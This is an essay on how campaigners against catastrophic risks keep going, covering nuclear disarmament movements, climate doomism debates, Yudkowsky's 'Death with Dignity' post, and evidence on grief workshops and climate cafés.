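Nuclear weapons cannot be abolished quickly, so organisers look for smaller goals that people can win. The freeze was the most successful of these interim goals. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, a demand that volunteers could explain on a doorstep and people could vote for. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, reports that a million people marched for it in New York in June 1982 and that more than 11 million Americans voted for it in referendums that year. Organisers narrowed the proposal where necessary. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes how the Californian measure at first also called for moving money from weapons to human needs. Organisers cut that part when polls showed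 that the measure would lose, and the revised measure passed.

The White House still rejected the freeze. By 1985, according to Sandman and Valenti, many of the millions who had joined could no longer rely on it for hope. Some found other approaches, and others stopped. A movement that relies on an interim goal for hope may therefore lose many members after a few years if the goal isn't met.

Winning also causes problems. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that mass concern about nuclear weapons usually fades when governments appear to be managing the problem again, even if they have not solved it. So a concession that encourages the most committed members can lead everyone else to stop participating.

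States without nuclear weapons could adopt the 2017 treaty banning them without the consent of the states that have them, so campaigners avoided the difficulty that had stopped the freeze and won the treaty. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the treaty's first review conference closed in early December 2026 with a joint declaration. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) adds that governments agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

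That is real progress for people who have worked on the treaty for a decade, but a campaign can keep meeting its goals while the danger it was founded to reduce gets worse. The nuclear powers have not joined, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned when the conference opened that nuclear risks were rising, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

Activists often fail to notice what they have won. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles, including those that millions of Europeans had marched against. When the German Green Party invited Cortright to a conference on the treaty, he found his hosts glum. They believed they had lost because they had failed to stop the missiles from arriving in 1983. He told them to celebrate the treaty and claim it as their own. Meyer similarly advises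 organisers to claim victory even when they win much less than they first demanded. Cortright has himself been an activist for decades and may give the movement too much credit. Meyer points out that officials rarely credit protesters, so researchers have to infer protesters' influence from policy changes that are otherwise hard to explain.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's advice to campaigners centres on reporting progress. Its guide, written with Ploughshares (a foundation separate from the Plowshares movement), recommends mentioning that the world had 70,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, and that public pressure helped reduce the number. A companion summary, *How Research Findings Drive Storytelling Imperatives* (2025), explains that most people don't believe they can influence nuclear policy, so they need to hear about people who did.

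Campaigners also try to describe the world they want. Sandman and Valenti complained that their movement had pictured the apocalypse very well but had hardly begun to picture a plausible world without nuclear weapons. The 2025 guide offers such a picture, in which governments spend on human needs and later generations live as they choose. It cites a 2021 survey in which almost four in five people said they would rather live in a world free of nuclear weapons, though only half could picture one coming about. It therefore advises campaigners to open with nearer steps that make people safer rather than with abolition, which makes most listeners sceptical. The guide tested these messages on the public but did not test whether they keep tired lobbyists in their jobs.

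### The dispute over climate doomism

Climate scientists' debate about hope has become a debate about "doomism", the claim that it is too late to prevent catastrophe. Doomism's most persistent opponent is Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In the Harvard Gazette's *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), he says he doesn't think doomism is "justified by the science" and that it "potentially leads us down a path of inaction".

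Mann's third reason is political. In a 2021 talk to physicists, he accused those who want to delay action of spreading a message that "disempowers us by making catastrophic change now seem inevitable". In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, he and Peter Hotez, a specialist in tropical medicine, attack what they call "climate doom porn", viral posts that predict runaway warming and imminent extinction. They say that polluters and oil states promote such posts, and complain that people who call themselves climate advocates dismiss talk of solutions as "hopium". Mann's own formula, "urgency and agency", in effect combines Benford's vocabularies of urgency and efficacy.

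The scientific reason is the strongest of the three. If temperatures level off soon after emissions stop, as current research indicates, cutting emissions never becomes pointless. The political reason is weaker, because an oil company can benefit from despair it did nothing to spread, but it may still be good for morale. The interviewer in Behavioral Scientist's *Urgency and Agency* admitted to bouts of climate despair, and wrote that she became angry when she realised that opponents of climate action might be using despair as a tool.

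The charge of doomism can also be too broad. In the Australian outlet Crikey, Mann extended it to "soft doomism", the view that governments will fail to cut emissions and that people should therefore focus on adapting. Some who hold this view are fatalists about cutting emissions. But expecting governments to fail is only pessimism, and if that counted as doomism, most of the IPCC authors in the *Guardian*'s survey would be doomists.

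Some writers on existential risk make a similar case for hope. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, but he argued that humanity could reach a state where the risk is low and stays low. He devoted his last chapter to what people might do in the ages that followed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that the world had a real chance of avoiding disaster from AI with fairly modest precautions and some luck, though he still thought the danger serious. In a 2024 essay on the diseases AI might cure, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. His company sells AI, which gives him another reason to emphasize its benefits. None of these writers has evidence comparable to the measured relation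 between emissions and temperature, so their hope depends much more on personal judgement.

### Whether hope distorts judgement

A leader who decides what to tell people based on how it will affect their morale will sometimes mislead them. The hundredth monkey story is an extreme case. In 1985 the philosopher Ron Amundson checked it against the reports of the Japanese scientists who had watched the monkeys. He found that potato-washing had spread gradually, as young monkeys learned it from their mothers and playmates, with no sudden leap.

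Leaders can usually raise hopes too high without inventing anything. If a director announces good news to the whole staff and asks people to bring bad news to her office, the staff will soon think the odds are better than she does. After a few years of hearing them talk, she may agree with them. This matters because people use the odds to decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory is using a method with a 5% chance of working when another has a 15% chance. If its leaders have kept spirits up by saying the first is 30% likely to work, the researchers will stay with the worse method.

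Defenders of hope reply that it can rest on the difference action makes rather than on a favourable forecast. If the chance of nuclear war over some period is 40% without a treaty and 35% with one, the outlook is poor either way, but the treaty is still worth working for. Someone who thinks this way can accept that the risk is high without losing her reason to continue. The 2025 guide argues similarly that every step towards abolition makes people safer "even if we never get all the way". Mann made a similar case in a newspaper article listed by Penn Today, under a headline saying that the world had failed to prevent climate change but that people would still decide how bad it gets. Tyler and McGraw's activists seem to have had this kind of hope, since they thought war both more likely and more preventable than their neighbours did.

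The reply works best for climate change, where each tenth of a degree avoided spares somebody harm. It is harder to apply to extinction, which either happens or does not. A researcher who has lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point will never see any sign of it, and may not find the thought enough to keep them going. People's estimates of how much their own work helps are also harder to check than the forecast, and just as open to wishful thinking.

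Cortright quotes the writer Rebecca Solnit's remark that "it is always too early to calculate effect." The remark may well keep a discouraged campaigner going, but it would equally comfort people whose project is useless. Organisers can limit this problem by agreeing before a campaign starts on what result would make them stop and try something else.

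## The case for acting without expecting success

A campaigner who works because she expects to win has less reason to carry on each time the odds get worse. The disarmament activists Benford studied responded to this problem by talking more about their duty to act, and some people rely on duty almost entirely. Someone who lobbies against a missile because she thinks building it is wrong still has that reason when the government orders two hundred more. People who expect catastrophe hear a lot of bad news, so they would benefit from a motive that bad news can't destroy.

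Catholic activists, climate scientists and one well-known writer on AI have all described acting out of duty rather than an expectation of success. They disagree about what the duty is, and some of them rely on hope more than they appear to.

### Witness

Members of the Plowshares movement call their actions "witness," which means acting to testify to what is right, whatever the result. A witness in court has done her part once she has told the truth, even if the jury ignores her. Eight people with hammers know they cannot disarm the United States. They dent a nose cone to show that the weapon is wrong and that they refuse to consent to it. They have done this by the time the guards arrive, so their action has not failed even if Congress pays for a new missile the following year.

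In a 1966 letter, the monk Thomas Merton advised Jim Forest, a young Catholic peace worker who had lost heart over the Vietnam War, not to depend on the hope of results. He wrote that Forest's work might achieve nothing, and that Forest would do better to concentrate on whether it was right and on the people he did it with.

Merton and the Berrigans cared about results but left them to God. Late in life Daniel Berrigan said he had never been seriously interested in outcomes, but also that good actions go somewhere, even if nobody can tell where. A believer can stop worrying about the outcome because she trusts God to look after it, while an atheist who copies the practice has to manage without that trust.

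### Lewis and the climate scientists

C. S. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told readers that they were exaggerating how new their situation was. They were already certain to die, many of them unpleasantly, and the bomb had added one more way to die. If it came, he wanted them to be working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

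Lewis then considered the objection that the bomb might end civilisation itself, and answered that civilisation will end anyway when the suns run down. A reader on LessWrong found this much weaker than the essay's opening, because it matters a good deal if humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it had to. The criticism seems right, since it is no comfort when a child dies at six that she would otherwise have died at ninety.

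Secular admirers tend to use only the essay's opening. It goes on to describe a humanist who knows he will lose to the universe and decides to "go down fighting" for human values. Lewis thought this position far better than despair or pleasure-seeking, but unstable. He argued that if nature is all that exists, it produced our values by accident, and we have no grounds for using them to condemn it. He concluded that people come from another world and must obey its law, which forbids them to put survival first, even the survival of the species.

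Humanists can reply that the origin of a value doesn't settle whether to act on it. Parents probably love their children because of how their ancestors evolved, but they don't take that as a reason to stop. Albert Camus had published the best-known statement of the humanist position a year earlier, in his novel *The Plague*. In it, a doctor accepts that his victories will never last but says that this is no reason to give up the struggle. Camus's position suits people who are fighting a danger better than Lewis's advice does, because a person can follow Lewis's advice without ever taking political action.

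Some climate scientists describe a more specific duty to make sure the powerful cannot plead ignorance. Ruth Cerezo-Mota, a climate modeller at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, spoke to the *Guardian* for its 2024 survey. In The Guardian Weekly's *Hopeless and broken I worry about the future my children are inheriting* (2024), she describes the moment when "everything clicked", after which she became depressed and could do little but survive. She recovered and went back to work. Explaining why scientists continue, she said of the powerful, "They can say they don't care, but they can't say they didn't know."

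Cerezo-Mota has chosen a result she can achieve. Even if emissions keep rising, she will have taken away an excuse. But bad news stopped her working for a time. Her reason for doing the work may have survived, but she didn't have the strength to act on it.

Other scientists in the survey relied on hope. Common Dreams reports that some drew it from younger people's activism, or from the finding that each tenth of a degree of warming avoided protects 140 million people from extreme temperatures. Henri Waisman, a French researcher, described despair and guilt at failing to change things faster, feelings that had grown stronger since he became a father. His guilt suggests that he still cared about results. A journalist chose which few scientists to quote, so their comments can't show how many climate scientists work mainly from duty.

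### Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a new strategy called "death with dignity". He had co-founded MIRI, which by then studied the dangers of superhuman AI. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), he wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to give such AI goals that don't lead it to kill everyone. He called survival "unattainable". He ended the post by offering nervous readers the option of treating it as an April Fool's joke. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and this offer were the only jokes in it.

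When the chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, so the work looks pointless. Yudkowsky suggested that people aim instead to help humanity die with more dignity, which he defined as the log odds of survival.

The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If *p* is the chance of survival, then

log odds = log₂ (*p* / (1 − *p*))

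and each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | about 2 to 1 | about 1 |

Yudkowsky pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, where a lot of good work hardly raises the chance near the bottom but would raise it a great deal in the middle. On a scale of log odds the curve becomes a straight line, so the same work earns the same credit anywhere on it. Going from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, and so does going from 50% to 67%.

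This gives people who fear extinction something like the climate scientists' tenths of a degree, because a researcher can add some dignity this year. It also helps people who disagree about the odds talk to each other. Someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can still agree that a project is worth about one bit.

The scale is less suitable for making decisions, as one reader showed with an example. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55%, so someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the gamble over a certain 0.5%. But averaging the log odds rates the gamble as equal to a certain chance of about 0.3%, so someone maximising average dignity would turn it down.

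### Why dignity was meant to prevent reckless gambles

Yudkowsky worried that people desperate to prevent everyone's death might start assuming whatever their plans need. Someone might assume that governments will cooperate, then that researchers will learn to read an AI's intentions, then that ten years remain. If each assumption independently has a one-in-five chance of being true, there is less than one chance in a hundred that he is planning for the real world. Yudkowsky thought that a person could safely make at most one such assumption in a lifetime, and that people who make them rarely keep count. He also expected plans in an untried field to go much worse than they look on paper.

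He made a similar argument against lying or breaking the law to save the world. Such acts would not save it, so the person would have done wrong for nothing. Liars would also lose the trust they would need if a real opportunity appeared. He thought that if humanity survived, it would probably be through unexpected luck, and that only people who had stayed honest and clear-headed would be able to use it. Lewis had similarly warned that nothing was more likely to destroy a nation than a determination to survive at any cost.

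The argument is sensible, but it does little to restrain a reader who agrees that the situation is desperate and thinks *his* scheme has a 10% chance. Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of his admirers might not be safe to be around, and said he had failed to teach them what he knew.

The post drew more than 500 comments. An early commenter objected that aiming for dignity meant giving up, and said they would not fight as hard for it. Another reader felt relieved at no longer having to pretend that a plan would work. A third had decided to try to solve alignment, and a fourth had cried and wanted advice on coping. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources last updated in April 2023, says that many people later posted their own emotional strategies for facing doom.

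*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but described the phrase "die with dignity" as "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that would still win the game, and playing to your outs means making the move that wins if that card turns up. This is a more cheerful way to think about poor odds, but it is also close to the habit of making convenient assumptions that Yudkowsky warned against, unless the player remembers how unlikely the card is.

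### How he has put the matter since

In 2023 an interviewer for the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky about a colleague's remark that MIRI had given up hope but not the fight. "I mean, what else is there to do?" he replied, according to the *Transcript*. He said that people without good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. If he ran OpenAI, he said, he would end the publicity, cut its ties to Microsoft if he could, and look for kinds of AI that were easier to align. He expected the company would still fail, but with more dignity.

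His institute soon became slightly more hopeful. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), it saw "a glimmer of hope" in the way policymakers and others had begun to discuss extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, but that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built it yet and governments can stop anyone from doing so. In 2022 Yudkowsky had thought it would make little difference if one or two companies held back, since another would destroy the world about a year later, but a worldwide ban would stop that company too.

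Kraus thinks that Yudkowsky's pessimism has hardly changed. Yudkowsky's appeal to the public, however, now relies a good deal on hope. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* quotes the last chapter of Yudkowsky's book, which asks readers to write to their representatives, vote, march and talk about the danger, and then to "live life well". The chapter ends with a prayer that humanity will rise to the occasion and win. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a University of Texas review, shares the book's alarm about the race to build superintelligence but is less optimistic that anyone can delay it for long enough.

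The book also recommends that if a country refused to join the ban and built a dangerous data centre, the treaty powers should destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional strikes, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. This looks like a gamble, and many disarmament campaigners would find it horrifying. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the powers would give clear warning and offer the country equal membership of the treaty, and that data centres can kill more people than nuclear weapons. Their argument depends mostly on that last claim, which would persuade only someone nearly as sure as they are about what superintelligence would do. Kraus thinks such confidence is premature.

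In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote again about how he copes, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. He dislikes drama and remembers that "it's not about me". He regards going mad at the end of the world as a cliché and has simply decided not to do it. He doubted that many readers could copy him. One reader asked what people should do if their lives had felt meaningful because they hoped to leave a mark on a world that would outlast them. Yudkowsky answered that they should stay still and die quietly until they thought of a better plan. This advice might keep someone calm, but it gives them no reason to work.

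### Fatalism, wasted effort and impossible duties

Mann's complaint that doomism discourages action applies strongly to a post telling people that the problem they work on will almost certainly defeat them. *Fighting without hope* tries to explain why some readers thought MIRI had given up when its staff were still doing research, writing and mentoring. It distinguishes epistemic hope (thinking that a plan will probably work), emotional hope (feeling good about the plan) and effort. Someone who gloomily puts the chance of success near zero has lost both kinds of hope, and readers assume that she has stopped trying too. But she may carry on because she doubts her own forecast, has something to protect, or is in the habit of trying.

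When accused of spreading despair, Yudkowsky replied that he had tried for years not to panic people, without much benefit, and that people cannot coordinate if their leaders mislead them about the odds. This is a good reason to publish an honest forecast but a poor reason to use the slogan. One reader pointed out that he could have replaced "dignity" with "heroism" and kept the whole argument. A director can tell her staff that the chance of success is 2% and explain what might raise it to 4% without asking them to think of themselves as dying. Nobody knows how many people the post drove out of the field or brought into it, and those who left in despair are probably underrepresented in the comments.

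If bearing witness matters and results don't, an activist has no obvious reason to change a method that isn't working, and she may spend two years in prison for an action that hardly anyone heard about. Defenders can reply that testimony is meant for an audience, so a careful witness has to consider who is listening and whether they understand her. This constrains her only a little, because she can always say that she told the truth and others refused to hear it. Cerezo-Mota's duty is stricter, since inaccurate or unread research would leave the powerful with their excuse. Yudkowsky's is the strictest in principle, because useless work earns no dignity, but in practice nobody can check whether a project has moved the odds from 1% to 2%.

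Philosophers commonly hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if catastrophe is certain, nobody can have a duty to prevent it. One answer is to choose a duty that people can still fulfil, such as warning others or refusing to take part, as people who bear witness do. Another is that very unlikely things are still possible, and a doctor may have a duty to attempt an operation that succeeds one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's version depends on this second answer, because doubling a chance of zero adds no dignity. It therefore requires a little hope, if only the belief that the forecast could be wrong.

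The odds also affect how much effort the duty requires. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky said he had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival at around 50%, where the same work would change it most, and that this had partly burned him out. He now thought the chance was close to zero, so he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

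## The case for facing fear and grief together

People can know exactly what their duty is and still be too frightened or miserable to do it. When Ruth Cerezo-Mota, the Mexican climate modeller, became depressed, she didn't need a better argument for modelling the climate. Some therapists and activists think people in her position need to feel their fear and grief fully, and with other people. In their view, a person who never speaks about her dread may stop feeling it and lose her reason for acting, or she may exhaust herself hiding it from colleagues and family. If she tells ten people that she cries over her data, and hears that two of them do as well, she can stop hiding it and put that energy into her work.

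### From Hiroshima to the despair workshop

Robert Jay Lifton developed the idea of psychic numbing from interviews he held in 1962 with survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. Many told him they had walked among the dead and dying, understood what they were seeing and felt nothing. Lifton thought this had protected them at first, since nobody could have taken in so much horror at once. But in some survivors the numbness lasted for years and left them listless and cut off from other people. He later argued that people who had never been near a bomb numbed themselves in a milder way to the weapons aimed at them.

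That later argument is much less secure. The survivors could describe their own loss of feeling, but people who never think about nuclear war may consider it unlikely or be busy raising children. Numbing also explains why people stay out of a movement better than it explains why members leave. The anti-nuclear activists whom Tyler and McGraw studied worried more than the general public did. For people like them, the important claim is that hiding such feelings is exhausting.

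Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and systems theory, turned these ideas into a method. Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025), published after her death that July at 96, explains that she regarded despair about nuclear and ecological dangers as a sign of care and thought people who refused to feel it became paralysed. In 1978 she chaired a week of academic meetings on threats to the planet, and asked the professors taking part to introduce themselves by describing a moment when the danger had become real to them. They talked about their children, and some wept. Macy noticed that they then worked together with unusual energy.

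Macy held her first public workshop the same year. In the early 1980s many thousands of people took part in what she called "despair and empowerment work", according to the Work That Reconnects Network's *From Despair to Empowerment*. Workshop leaders formed a support group, Interhelp, and Macy published a handbook for them in 1983. Her participants did most of the talking and spoke about their feelings, whereas the audiences for Helen Caldicott's "bombing run" speech mostly listened.

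### Inside a workshop

Macy and her collaborators later arranged the exercises in four stages and renamed the method the Work That Reconnects. Workshops have lasted from an evening to a lunar month, according to *The Work That Reconnects* on Joanna Macy's website. A typical short version is the five-evening series of group exercises, poetry and song that St Mary's Cathedral in Edinburgh advertised in *Work that Reconnects* (2025).

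The first stage is gratitude, which Tricycle's *What Joanna Macy Taught Me About Facing Eco-Grief* calls a counterintuitive place to start. People sit in pairs, and the facilitator reads out the start of a sentence, such as "Some things I love about being alive are". One partner finishes it and keeps talking for a couple of minutes while the other listens silently. Then they swap. Remembering what they value is meant to help people look at a loss more steadily.

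The second stage is "honouring our pain for the world". In one common exercise, the group sits in a circle around a stone, some dead leaves, a stick and an empty bowl. Anyone who wants to speak steps in and picks one up: the stone for fear, the leaves for sorrow, the stick for anger, or the bowl for numbness and not knowing what to do. The others say only that they have heard. At the end, the facilitator suggests a second meaning for each object. The leaves can also stand for love, for example, because people grieve for things they love, and the stone for courage, because it takes courage to admit to being afraid.

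This second meaning is central to the theory. Active Hope's *The Work That Reconnects*, an extract from a book Macy wrote with the resilience trainer Chris Johnstone, says that people who face their distress come to see it differently and "learn to feel strengthened by it", but that the distress does not disappear. So a workshop could succeed by Macy's standard even if everyone left as sad as they arrived. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the method harder to test, because a questionnaire about anxiety might miss the benefit.

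In the third stage, "seeing with new eyes", participants try to see themselves as part of a larger living system and a longer history. One person may play a descendant seven generations from now and ask another what it was like to live in such a dangerous time and where they found the strength to act. In the last stage, "going forth", participants tell a partner what they want to do, what skills and help they have, what might stop them, and what first step they can take within a day. People who wept earlier in the weekend may leave having promised to do something specific, such as telephone a councillor.

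### The spread to climate groups

The Good Grief Network, an American non-profit, has the most structured programme. LaUra Schmidt devised it with help from Aimee Lewis Reau, and the network says Schmidt was inspired by twelve-step groups for families of alcoholics, particularly Adult Children of Alcoholics. Members meet weekly for ten weeks and take one step at a time. The first step in the network's *10 Steps To Personal Resilience in a Chaotic Climate* (2018) is "Accept The Problem And Its Severity", and the last is about putting effort back into meaningful work. On its sign-up form, the network limits groups to 15 people, including facilitators, and warns that the programme is not therapy. Members listen and share without debating or giving advice.

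One participant, in a testimonial the network published, credits the meetings with relieving a build-up of climate grief "that was leading to burn out". The theory predicts this effect, but the network chose which testimonials to publish.

Extinction Rebellion, a British group that began blocking roads and bridges in 2018 to demand action on climate change, brought grief work into a protest movement. One of its ten principles calls for a "regenerative culture", and local groups have held grief circles and run workshops based on Macy's exercises. Scientists have tried the method too. *Making Space*, by Astronomers for Planet Earth, describes a three-week workshop in which fourteen of the group's members meditated, role-played and held rituals, led by a fellow member and an eco-therapist.

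Climate cafés require less commitment. Jess Pepper started the first in 2015, borrowing the idea from Death Cafés, where strangers meet to talk about dying. A session often lasts ninety minutes, and people usually don't have to come back.

### Climate scientists and group therapy

Scientists may particularly need such groups, since many of them keep emotion out of their work. In 2019 the climate scientist Daniel Gilford and four other professionals wrote in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that colleagues sometimes see admitting distress as a sign of weakness or lost objectivity. Scientists therefore avoid the people best placed to support them. In *Climate emotions*, Duggan, Haddaway and Badullovich (2021) analysed 73 handwritten letters from climate researchers about their feelings and called for places where researchers could discuss those feelings.

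In February 2022 a Swedish film crew tried this with scientists in the United States. The crew invited 92, of whom 15 responded favourably, and chose seven who had never met one another, including an ecologist, an entomologist and two atmospheric scientists. The seven spent two days at a New Jersey hotel with the therapist Richard Beck, who had worked with survivors of Hurricane Katrina and the September 11 attacks, as Briody notes in his review of the film, *Climate in Therapy*.

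The seven scientists talked for nearly thirteen hours over two days, often with little direction from Beck. In the guided sessions they pictured a favourite place, drew their greatest fear, practised speaking to a child from the future, and discussed whether to have children. Researchers who had no part in the sessions later analysed the transcripts and counted 135 direct expressions of negative feeling and 56 of positive feeling. They found no open disagreement. All seven scientists stayed to the end, and several said that it had helped. One had noticed that colleagues never discussed how climate change made them feel, and had wondered "if that was just me". Another realised that they feared the changing climate less than people's willingness to let it continue.

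The study shows that seven scientists could speak frankly to strangers and were glad they had. It can't show that they became less distressed or worked better afterwards, because nobody measured their distress before and after or followed up on their work. They had volunteered for a film, and the cameras may have changed what they said. The researchers acknowledged in The Conversation that they don't know how long the relief lasts. They added that strangers may find it easier to be open, so a university should be careful about trying this with colleagues from the same department.

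In *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress*, Calabria and Marks (2024) looked for all publications on climate scientists' psychological experience and found only about twenty. Several were commentaries or personal reflections, and three analysed letters from the same collection. The scientists coped by joking, keeping some distance from the subject, enjoying the science, and working on solutions. Few explored their feelings to understand them, though this finding rests mainly on a survey of 215 climate experts in Lithuania.

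Most of these scientists seem to have kept going without facing their grief, which counts against the view that people must face it to keep going. Defenders of that view can reply that the surveys missed anyone who had already broken down and left.

Calabria and Marks favour facing painful feelings. They argue that a scientist who accepts a terrible reality, instead of struggling against it, frees energy for useful action. But no study in their review tested this on scientists. Their main evidence is a study of people caring for a terminally ill relative, in which more accepting carers were less distressed. They also cite a theory that people have a limited supply of self-control and use it up by holding emotions in. The evidence for that theory has weakened since 2016, when 23 laboratories repeated one of its standard experiments on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect. The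 experiment lasted minutes, so hiding grief for years might still be tiring, but nobody has measured whether talking about it frees energy.

They also see some value in distance. One scientist in their review said that a rest from constant climate news had let her rededicate herself to the fight. People may do best if they face the danger at some times and put it aside at others.

### Before-and-after studies and trials

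Academic research on Macy's method is "only just getting going" nearly fifty years after her first workshop, according to Mind & Life's *Systems Change The Work That Reconnects* (2026). The best recent evidence comes from a university course that used one of her exercises among many others. In *Effects of a Novel Psychosocial Climate Resilience Course on Climate Distress*, Epel, Mishra and colleagues (2025) followed students who took the course on eight University of California campuses in spring 2024. Each week for ten weeks, the students meditated, discussed interviews with experts, shared their feelings and planned a climate project in a group. Macy's exercise asked them to write a letter to the planet expressing their sorrow and saying what they would do.

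Among about 120 students who answered questions before and after the course, average climate distress fell from 1.83 to 1.57 on a five-point scale. They also felt less anxious, less stressed and less alone with their climate worries, and spent more time raising awareness with others. The improvements in distress and general mental health lasted among the roughly 70 who answered again five months later. The students became less inclined to think humanity was doomed but, oddly, also less inclined to think it would make the changes needed to prevent catastrophe. If both results are right, the course made them more active without making them expect success.

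However, the students had chosen the course, and they weren't compared with students who hadn't taken it. People often sign up for help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned some groups of elementary school children to make art and hold philosophical discussions about climate change, and compared them with groups that did not. Anxiety about the environment fell during the study, but no more among the children who took part than among the others. Without the comparison group, the sessions would have appeared to work. Even if the California course did help, its designers can't tell whether the shared grief, the meditation or the project was responsible.

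Most other evidence comes from what participants say. De Jong, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Climate cafés as a space for navigating climate emotions*, searched for academic studies of the cafés and found none that qualified. They used 41 websites, news stories and organisations' reports instead, none of which described a formal evaluation. The figures in these sources are mostly favourable. For instance, of 250 people who attended cafés run by the youth organisation Force of Nature in 2022, 75% said they felt more hopeful.

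Newer studies are small. Calabria and Marks's *What happens in Climate Cafés* (2024) reports interviews with seven women, who said they felt heard and more connected to other people, and whom the researchers spoke to again three months later. Bryan-Carbonell and Merghani (2025) surveyed about 26 people before and after a café at York University in Toronto, but asked about motivation only afterwards, so their survey can't show whether it rose. Controlled trials are just beginning. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* describes a plan to randomly assign 50 distressed people aged 14 to 25 to usual care alone or to usual care plus three sessions with a professional and exercises on a phone.

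Researchers have studied committed campaigners even less. Gelderman (2022) ran two grief workshops for nine young climate organisers in Edmonton, Canada, and studied the stories they told about their grief. A movement would most want to know whether campaigners who attend such groups are still campaigning five years later, but no published study appears to have checked.

### Harm, untrained leaders and inaction

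Talking about distress can make some people feel worse. Of 53 people who attended online cafés run by a Toronto group, 16% reported feeling overwhelmed, partly by other people's emotions, although 87% would refer others to the programme. For years, employers and hospitals also offered people a single session to talk through a trauma soon after it happened. In randomised trials, the session did not prevent post-traumatic stress, and in one trial burn patients who had received it were doing worse a year later than those who had not. Grief about the climate differs from a recent burn, and climate groups don't press anyone to speak. The trial with children is also mildly reassuring, since those who expressed their feelings about climate change did not become more anxious, but it was a small pilot and might have missed harm to a few.

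A frightened or suicidal participant may need more help than a volunteer can give. In its 2018 manual, the Good Grief Network told organisers that its creators were not mental health experts "and you don't have to be either", but added that some people might need a therapist as well. The network now trains and certifies its facilitators. Among climate cafés, De Jong and colleagues found that three organisations require anyone running a café in their name to take their training, while in other records training was only recommended or not mentioned. Some participants complained that badly run sessions had left them feeling disconnected. Nobody seems to have compared trained facilitators with untrained ones, so it isn't clear how much training a café needs.

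Organisers also disagree about whether sharing emotion should lead to action. In the De Jong review, 12 records described cafés as places free of pressure to act, and 16 described them as places to plan action. Some participants wanted more practical solutions than they got. *Disrupting the Climate Distress Cascade*, a Canadian study, found that people with more social support had a stronger sense of belonging and were less distressed, but its results suggested that reducing distress may not be enough to get people to act as a group. The California students became more active, but they also had a group project to finish, which may partly explain the change.

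This worry applies mostly to people who haven't yet done anything about the climate. An ecologist who already works on it fifty hours a week is unlikely to neglect the forest because she spends ninety minutes a month talking about her grief in a group. The group could still be a poor use of her evening if it leaves her sadder or if she would rather spend the time swimming. Because no one can predict from the evidence who will benefit, an employer who offers such a group has good reason to make attendance voluntary and to ask participants how they are some months later.

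## The case for ordinary working lives and lasting organisations

Some people think that work against catastrophe is like any other demanding job. They think people keep going when the work fits into a normal life, and that a cause survives if it doesn't depend on any one person's morale. Most people who stay in a demanding job for thirty years don't need ceremonies to keep them there. They have a salary, colleagues and deadlines, and they go home in the evening. An ecologist who goes swimming instead of discussing her grief may have found a good way to keep working.

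This view is attractive because it requires so little of anyone. Over thirty years, nearly every campaigner will lose hope for a while, fall out with a close friend or stop caring about her duty. If hope, friendship or duty was all that kept her going, she may then quit. Someone with an ordinary post in an established organisation still has to go to work, and she may feel better after a few months. If she leaves, the organisation hires someone else to do the work.

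### Thirty peace activists in Colorado

Downton and Wehr (1997) interviewed thirty peace activists in Colorado to learn why some people stay in a movement after its first excitement has passed. *The Persistent Activist* describes the activists' lives under changed names, and *Persistent Pacifism* (Wehr and Downton, 1998) uses the interviews to develop a theory of how commitment lasts.

Members of Jonah House would recognise parts of the theory. The activists Wehr and Downton studied felt bonded to a peace group, shared a vision with its other members and had come to think of themselves as activists. But they also built peace work into their everyday lives and found ways to manage their other responsibilities, other people's criticism and the risk of burnout. Wehr and Downton thought these activists were rational in choosing what to do and inventive in arranging their lives to do it, and complained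 that researchers had largely neglected this inventiveness.

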